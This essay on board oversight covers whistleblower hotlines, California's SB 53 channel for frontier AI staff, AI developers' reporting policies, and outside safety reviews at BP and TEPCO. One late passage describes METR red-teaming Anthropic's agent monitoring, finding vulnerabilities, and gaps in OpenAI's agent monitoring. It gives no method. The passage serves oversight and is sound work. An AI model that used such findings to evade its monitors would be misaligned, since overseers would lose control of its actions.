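Executives sometimes treat a quiet hotline as good news. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that many leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports. They observe in an article, republished by NAVEX as *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, that a company can achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. The article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

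NAVEX, the largest supplier of hotlines, let Stubben and Welch analyse more than two million anonymized reports by employees of over 1,000 listed American companies, which normally keep such records private. The journal version of their main study appeared in 2020. Their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), covers more than 900 companies and every kind of complaint, from accounting and harassment to theft and workplace safety. They compared three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports, with later lawsuits against the company.

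| Change when use of the system is one standard deviation higher | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Stubben and Welch suggest that reports help managers deal with problems before they grow. More troubled companies should have both more reports and more lawsuits, so it is fairly striking that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. But companies that used their systems more were also more profitable and, among the larger ones, better governed, and good management could explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. All the companies had bought a hotline from the same supplier, so the study compares active users with inactive ones, not companies with and without a channel. It also provides little evidence about directors, because the benefit the researchers describe comes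 from informing managers.

The number of reports can mislead a board. If Factory A has twice as many problems as Factory B, but its staff are much less willing to report them, the board may receive fewer reports from Factory A.

| | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual problems | 40 | 20 |
| Share that staff report | 10% | 60% |
| Reports the board hears about | 4 | 12 |
| Problems that an independent audit finds | 10 | 10 |
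| Audit findings that staff had already reported | 1 | 6 |
| Estimated total number of problems | 4 × 10 / 1 = 40 | 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 |

A director who sees only the third row would worry about the wrong factory. The audit corrects this by showing how much staff leave unreported. If staff had reported one in ten of the problems that auditors found, they probably reported about one in ten of the others too. The estimate is rough when numbers are this small (a second match would halve Factory A's estimate to 20), and it assumes that auditors and staff don't just notice the same obvious faults. But a board needs no technical knowledge to ask how many of the faults that auditors, regulators and customers found last year had first been reported on the hotline. Boeing's Speak Up figures, which fell before the door plug blew out, would have been easier to interpret alongside that number. Welch has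 argued that boards should demand data on internal reporting, according to Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*.

### California's channel for AI safety

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, extends whistleblower channels beyond accounting concerns in one industry. Its whistleblower section, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces, requires an internal channel that works as follows:

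1. The duty applies to large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. A "covered employee" can use the channel anonymously. This is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.
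3. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.
4. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
5. At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
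6. If a disclosure alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share it does not apply to that person.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, praises the quarterly reports for giving the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. On a plain reading, the company must share the disclosures themselves, so a slide saying that staff had raised "several concerns about testing" would not be enough. This requirement is much stronger than section 301, which has directors set up a procedure but does not specify any document for them to read.

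Step 5 has weaknesses too. Officers receive the same material as directors, so a chief executive will read an employee's criticism of his decision to release a model unless the employee accuses him of wrongdoing. Many engineers who think an executive has misjudged a risk would hesitate to make that accusation. Even if they did, step 6 only removes the duty to show him the report and doesn't forbid anyone to do so. A quarter is also a long time to wait when a company is about to release a model. A board could fix this delay by adopting its own rule that any report about a planned release goes to its safety committee at once.

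LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and that restricting the channel to covered employees makes this easier. If eight people tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a complaint about those tests probably came from one of them. The Act also does not specify what makes a channel "reasonable", so a company could have it run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

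The law's coverage is also narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee worried about a smaller or slower harm may not know whether the law applies. Late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, although AI developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

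### Who reads a report first

Under OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in January 2026, anyone who works for the company can use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the reporter and the company keep corresponding. The compliance team reads reports first. It reviews safety concerns with experts in the subject and may then pass them to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. If allegations of misconduct are serious enough, the company "may" notify the board's audit committee.

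The compliance team therefore decides whether directors hear about a concern. This filter is defensible because researchers often disagree about safety, and a committee could not settle every dispute. But the test of whether the right people made a decision works badly when the complaint is about those people. In 2023, OpenAI's directors most needed to know whether the chief executive was describing safety reviews correctly, and a complaint about that should not have to go through staff who work under him.

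The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies, called OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it also listed several of SB 53's requirements that the policy does not mention, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The law binds OpenAI to these requirements, and the company may follow them in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

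AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not published. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the framework and so will understand them, but who will often have approved the decision in question. Reports about that officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, so these reports reach a director, but she is also an executive and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers.

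The European Union has wider protections. Its 2019 whistleblower directive requires organisations with at least 50 staff to have an internal channel, according to a summary by the anti-corruption centre U4, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. An impartial person or department must follow up each report, but the directive does not require companies to send reports to their directors. OpenAI's policy has an appendix for EU countries that covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. In it, OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The main policy has no such promise about consent for American staff.

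| Rule or policy | Who reads a report first | Whether directors can see it unedited |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company chooses | Yes, at least quarterly, though the Act does not say who prepares the material |
| OpenAI's policy, January 2026 | Compliance team | Only if that team escalates it; the policy does not promise the original text |
| Anthropic's policy, December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | The president can, but the published route runs through executives |
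| EU directive | An impartial person or department | The directive does not require it |

Where SB 53 applies, its quarterly duty is in addition to any commitments in a company's own policy. Other large developers have disclosed less about their channels. AIWI noted in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

### False and trivial reports

A hotline attracts complaints about broken thermostats as well as dangerous faults. Companies usually have staff sort the reports, but then staff are again filtering what reaches the board.

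A board committee can catch some wrongly dismissed safety reports by reading a random sample of closed reports in full. Suppose staff close 400 reports in a year without telling the board, and 20 of them were wrongly dismissed. If the committee reads 30 of the 400 at random, it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Staff also have a reason to close reports carefully if they know a director may read any of them. The committee would still need someone able to recognise a bad dismissal, and it should see every report that names an executive.

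Sorting reports by how solid they look can also be a mistake. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) found that second-hand reports were on average more useful than first-hand ones for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Employees tend to report minor grievances first-hand, whereas second-hand reports more often accuse a colleague of something serious. Reports with few details were useful too, because some employees wait to find out who will reply before they say more. Welch and Stubben don't recommend acting on a second-hand report without checking it, which is largely what OpenAI's directors did with Sutskever's memo.

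Deliberately false reports are a smaller problem for channel design than they might seem. OpenAI's policy withdraws protection from anyone who raises a concern knowing it to be false or misleading, which is sensible so long as the accused executive doesn't decide what the reporter knew. Honest employees face a gap in SB 53. LawAI points out that they need only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause to believe" to claim protection from retaliation. An engineer with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the retaliation section if the company identified and dismissed them.

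### Confidentiality agreements and retaliation

Confidentiality agreements mostly restrict what employees tell outsiders, so they should not stop employees from reporting concerns to the company's own board. They can still make staff fear that criticism will cost them money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

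OpenAI (2026) now states that employees have the right to report to government agencies. It says it still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping the details of their models from competitors. SB 53 accommodates this interest by protecting disclosures to particular people, including California's attorney general, federal authorities and managers with authority over the employee, but not disclosures to the press. It also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making the protected disclosures.

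*Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* recounts that current and former AI employees have asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Including former employees would be especially useful to directors, since people who have left cannot be fired for speaking. OpenAI's policy protects former employees only in its EU appendix.

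Retaliation is hard to prove because employers can nearly always point to another reason. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

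SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the action while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

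Other American laws can push employees away from internal channels. The Supreme Court has held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only inside their company, so an employee with a securities complaint is safer telling the SEC as well. AIWI also cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. About three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had done the same, so a high share is partly to be expected. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass a law designed for AI companies, which it was still considering in August 2026.

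A board can protect whistleblowers without waiting for Congress. European banks need their directors' approval to remove the head of risk. An AI developer could require its safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who had filed a safety report in the past year. Welch and Stubben found that 71.5% of people who used hotlines gave their names, so the committee could usually match a proposed dismissal to a report. For anonymous reports, it would have to look for patterns, such as several people leaving a team soon after a complaint about its work.

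## Independent technical advice to the board

A whistleblower channel works only if an employee recognises a danger and reports it. Directors can also hire an outside expert to look for dangers and to judge what executives tell them. BP did this after an explosion on 23 March 2005 at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

That August the federal Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel to review how the company oversaw refinery safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker panel after its chair, the former secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, a trade union's refinery safety specialist and several former oil and chemical company engineers. The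 panel and its consultants examined all five of BP's American refineries, not just the one where the explosion had happened.

### What BP's directors read

The panel concentrated on process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Before the explosion, BP judged process safety mainly by injury rates, but injuries from accidents such as falls can decline every year at a refinery whose pressure valves go untested.

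A committee of BP's board received a safety report every year. The Baker panel read the reports for 1999 to 2005 and found many warnings in them, usually alongside more reassuring information.

| Report year | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Equipment failure "remains a high risk issue" | BP's safety record was in the top quarter of its industry |
| 2002 | No division had completed all the actions from its own accident investigations | Injuries causing time off work were 20% less frequent |
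| 2003 | Sites were applying the process safety standard inconsistently | Major incidents involving equipment integrity fell from 63 to 37 |
| 2004 | "Widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic rules had not materially improved | Injuries were 6% less frequent |
| 2005 | Staff were still tracking and completing actions poorly | Leaving out Texas City, performance matched BP's past improvement |

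The reports described serious accidents at named sites, and the one for 2003 linked a fire at Texas City to failings in process safety. But they did not show directors how each refinery was performing. Managers combined the refineries' figures at every level as they passed them up, so the division that ran refining and marketing did not see them separately. Leaks at the Toledo refinery and overdue inspections at Whiting, in Indiana, both increased between 2002 and 2004. In the 2002 report, management promised to monitor leaks and overdue inspections across the company. The later reports did not discuss the results for either, an omission a director could have noticed with only the previous year's report.

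The panel concluded that there was a "substantial gulf" between how well BP managed process safety and how well the company thought it did. It found that the board had fallen short of best practice by not ensuring that management had an effective process safety system, but it did not accuse the directors of breaking the law. The panel never met the board and relied on committee papers, extracts from minutes, interviews with executives and a presentation by the company secretary. Its findings are therefore better evidence of the information directors received than of the questions they asked.

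BP had already paid for outside advice. A consulting firm reviewed its compliance with health, safety and environmental law in 2000 and 2003, and concluded the second time that BP's American systems were less developed than its competitors'. It also found that management did not fully understand the gaps in compliance. The panel reported that the 2003 findings went to the chief executive's meeting, but it did not mention the directors.

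### An expert who answered to the board

BP was better at finding faults than at correcting them. In the middle of 2005, its refining business had 2,378 unfinished safety actions, almost a third of them overdue. At Toledo, auditors in 2004 found seven unfinished actions that were ten years old. In 2000, three accidents within two weeks at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, had led to more than 800 recommendations, but BP had not fully applied the lessons in America.

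The Baker panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report annually to the directors on the company's progress, and the board would publish each report. Directors would also work out what expertise they needed to challenge management's account of process safety.

In March 2006 the panel's outside consultants identified a safety problem in a unit at Whiting that staff had treated as a matter of cost and reliability. Thin metal disks protected the unit's pressure relief valves from the chemicals inside, but pressure had built up between the disks and the valves, which could have stopped the valves from working. Operators had been recording the problem at seven of the eight valves in their quarterly logs for two years. BP alerted its other refineries, but the consultants found that Texas City had missed a related fault that June,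 and in November Indiana's safety regulator alleged similar faults in another unit at Whiting.

In May 2007 the board appointed Duane Wilson to monitor progress on the panel's recommendations at the five refineries, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson, a former vice president for refining technology at ConocoPhillips, had served on the panel, so he understood what it had meant but was poorly placed to notice anything it had overlooked.

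Two years into this arrangement, Texas City still had serious problems. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes a 2009 inspection in which the federal workplace safety agency cited 439 "willful" violations at the refinery. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty for failing to correct hazards there. The citations and penalty are evidence that the repairs were late, but they don't establish that Wilson failed to warn the directors, since an adviser can report a delay accurately without having the power to end it.

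The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had also wanted BP to appoint a director with refinery and process safety experience. BP instead added several directors with related backgrounds and used an independent refinery expert to advise the board's safety committee. The agency accepted this alternative in May 2016, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. It based its decision on measures BP had submitted, so its approval is weak evidence that the directors became better informed. An adviser can spend weeks inside a plant, but an expert director can vote and take part in every board discussion.

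### The rig outside the expert's remit

The April 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon. Wilson's remit covered refineries and did not require him to examine offshore drilling.

After Texas City, BP developed a robust company-wide system for managing risk, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Macondo well did not benefit from it. In BP's annual report for 2009, the chief executive wrote that injuries had fallen 20% in a year and major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen 90% since 2005. The report contained no comparable measures of process safety for drilling. It was written for shareholders, and the directors may have seen different information, but it suggests that the company still knew more about injuries than about the risk of a blowout.

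A wider remit might not have saved the rig, because a refinery engineer would have struggled to judge a deepwater well and an annual review could easily miss decisions that a crew made in a single day. But BP had defined the expert's job by where the last disaster happened. A board can avoid this by listing every hazard that could kill many people or ruin the company, and noting who checks each one independently of the managers responsible. It might still send its first adviser to the refineries, but the directors would then know that nobody independent was checking the offshore wells and would have chosen to accept that risk.

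### Tokyo Electric's two sources of advice

Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which suffered a severe accident after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. In September 2012 the company set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee of five Japanese and foreign experts to advise its board. Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator, chaired the committee. It supervised a reform task force led by the company's president and planned to meet every two months, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform*.

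The company then created a permanent Nuclear Safety Oversight Office. It would work outside the nuclear division, report directly to the board and have a head from outside the company, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco to set up independent office to oversee own nuclear safety efforts* (2013). TEPCO's *Establishment of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office* (2013) named John Crofts, formerly of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, as its head. The office had about 20 members, according to TEPCO's *Overview of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office*. Having both bodies makes sense because five visiting experts have little to lose by criticising the company but see little of its daily work, while 20 resident staff see much more of that work but depend on the company for their careers.

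Most of the evidence that these bodies changed anything comes from the committee. It found significant progress towards a stronger safety culture (World Nuclear News, *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*), but it based this finding on a review of the company's self-assessment. Klein had also belonged to a group of experts that helped prepare the 2013 reform plan, so he was partly judging his own advice, as Wilson was at BP.

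Klein still criticised the company publicly, complaining in NucNet's *Committee criticises Tepco on safety reforms and communications* that poor communication was undermining the hard work of many people there. In January 2019, more than five years after the oversight office began work, the committee was still proposing improvements to governance and internal oversight, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. The directors were clearly receiving outside criticism, but it is much harder to tell whether they learned of technical problems sooner.

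### Terms that keep an adviser independent

The terms of an adviser's appointment largely determine whether directors get an independent opinion or one that repeats management's view. The Baker panel worked under a published charter and recommended slightly different terms for the monitor who followed.

| Question | The panel's charter | The panel's proposal for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the adviser? | BP's chief executive, with authority delegated by the board | The board, using a set process to ensure independence |
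| Who pays? | The BP subsidiary that ran the refineries | BP provides the resources |
| What can the adviser see? | Relevant documents, sites and staff, except legally privileged material | The commentary promises technical support and expertise but does not list records or staff |
| Can management edit the report? | It can comment and seek factual corrections; the panel decides | The commentary sets no rule |
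| Who reads the report? | The chief executive first, then the Chemical Safety Board, employees and the public | The board and the public, every year |
| Who follows up? | The charter assigns nobody | The board, with the monitor's help |

Letting BP's chief executive choose the people who would judge his own management was an obvious weakness. The panel still criticised the company's executives, probably in part because other terms protected it. The Chemical Safety Board had specified what kinds of expert should serve and that the report should be public. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. A board hiring an adviser without a regulator's involvement should choose the adviser itself and control their pay and dismissal.

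It is hard to avoid having the company pay the adviser, but who pays matters less than who can stop the payments. Access to records is probably more important than either, since an adviser who sees only selected records will repeat any errors in the selection. An exception for legally privileged material is reasonable, but a company could abuse it by sending every unfavorable test result through its lawyers. The adviser should at least tell directors what management withheld and why.

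Outside advisers make mistakes, so management should be able to correct them. But management could also use "factual corrections" to soften a judgement, so directors should receive the adviser's draft and management's comments together. The board can then publish a version without commercial or security secrets. OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of the WilmerHale review, so outsiders could not check the findings about the company's former board.

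Following up on audit findings requires an exact definition of "finished". At BP's refinery in Carson, California, staff marked findings as closed once they had a plan to fix them, before anyone had carried it out. The panel wanted people from outside each refinery to verify repairs, and executives to hear about missed deadlines. Directors could ask for a list of those missed deadlines, sorted by how many times BP had extended each one.

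### Outside reviews of AI developers

Companies developing frontier AI have begun to let outsiders test their safety measures. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Red teaming Anthropic agent monitoring*, a review of some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). One METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer his questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Opus 4.6 model. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents.

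METR had less time at first in a separate investigation at OpenAI that year. According to METR's account, quoted in a LessWrong comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. To its credit, OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice to see more data and run more experiments, but the company under review was still deciding how much access was enough. If a board commissions the work, the adviser can raise a dispute over access with the directors.

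These reviews help a board only if directors learn of the findings and pursue them. Publication makes that easier, because a director can read METR's summary without asking an executive for it. Directors also need no technical training to follow up on the statement that Anthropic has fixed "some" of the vulnerabilities. They can ask which ones remain, who is responsible for them, and when METR will test the repairs. A board's safety committee could require the reviewer to present the full findings, including any too sensitive to publish, with executives out of the room for part of the meeting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also use its right to request an outside review.

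One researcher working for three weeks can also examine much less than the Baker panel did in more than a year. The researcher can find weaknesses in a particular system, but judging whether a developer's managers hear about problems and correct them would require interviews, old records and repeated visits, as it did at BP.

### Cost, secrecy and deference

Cost is a weak objection to outside advice for a company whose accidents can be enormous. BP's settlement with the American government over Macondo was $18.7 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. If outside advice cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one such bill every 1,870 years. BP is an extreme example, and a small manufacturer might do better to spend the money on its own internal auditors. An adviser also takes up engineers' time. The Baker panel found that BP had overloaded refinery staff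 with well-meant initiatives, so another set of recommendations could delay more urgent repairs.

Secrecy matters more for AI developers, because a detailed account of how to evade a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to do so. That is a good reason to restrict publication of the findings, but not to keep them from directors, who already have a duty to protect the company's secrets. The Baker panel's charter allowed its members to use BP's information only for their review, and an AI developer could impose a similar condition.

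Suitable advisers are scarce, and many have worked in the industry they are judging. BP's panel dealt with this by mixing industry engineers with a union specialist, academics and people from other dangerous fields. AI developers have fewer people to choose from. An organisation that reviews several developers can compare their practices, but it will tend to miss the same problems at each one.

Advisers who hope for more work have a reason to soften their criticism. A long, non-renewable term reduces that temptation, as does a rule that only the board can end the contract early. Publishing their advice also helps, because an adviser who approved a dangerous plant would have to explain that approval after an accident. None of these measures removes the risk that an expert who works with the same managers for five years will come to sympathise with them.

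The hardest problem is that directors may defer to the adviser as they once deferred to the chief executive. Delaware's reliance rule makes this tempting because it protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts as well as on executives. Deference is especially dangerous when the adviser's information comes from management. Suppose executives fail to report 20 of every 100 dangerous flaws, and an adviser with full access finds 70% of those 20. The board doesn't learn about the other six. If the records that executives give the adviser omit half of the 20, the adviser misses those ten and three of the remaining ten. The board then doesn't learn about 13 flaws, even though the adviser is just as skilled and the two reports agree.

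Directors can check independent technical advice by asking what the adviser did not examine, which records came from management, and where the adviser and the responsible executive disagree. They should then hear from both about the disagreements. A director who cannot judge a pressure valve or a language model can still tell whether each expert has inspected it or only read the summary.
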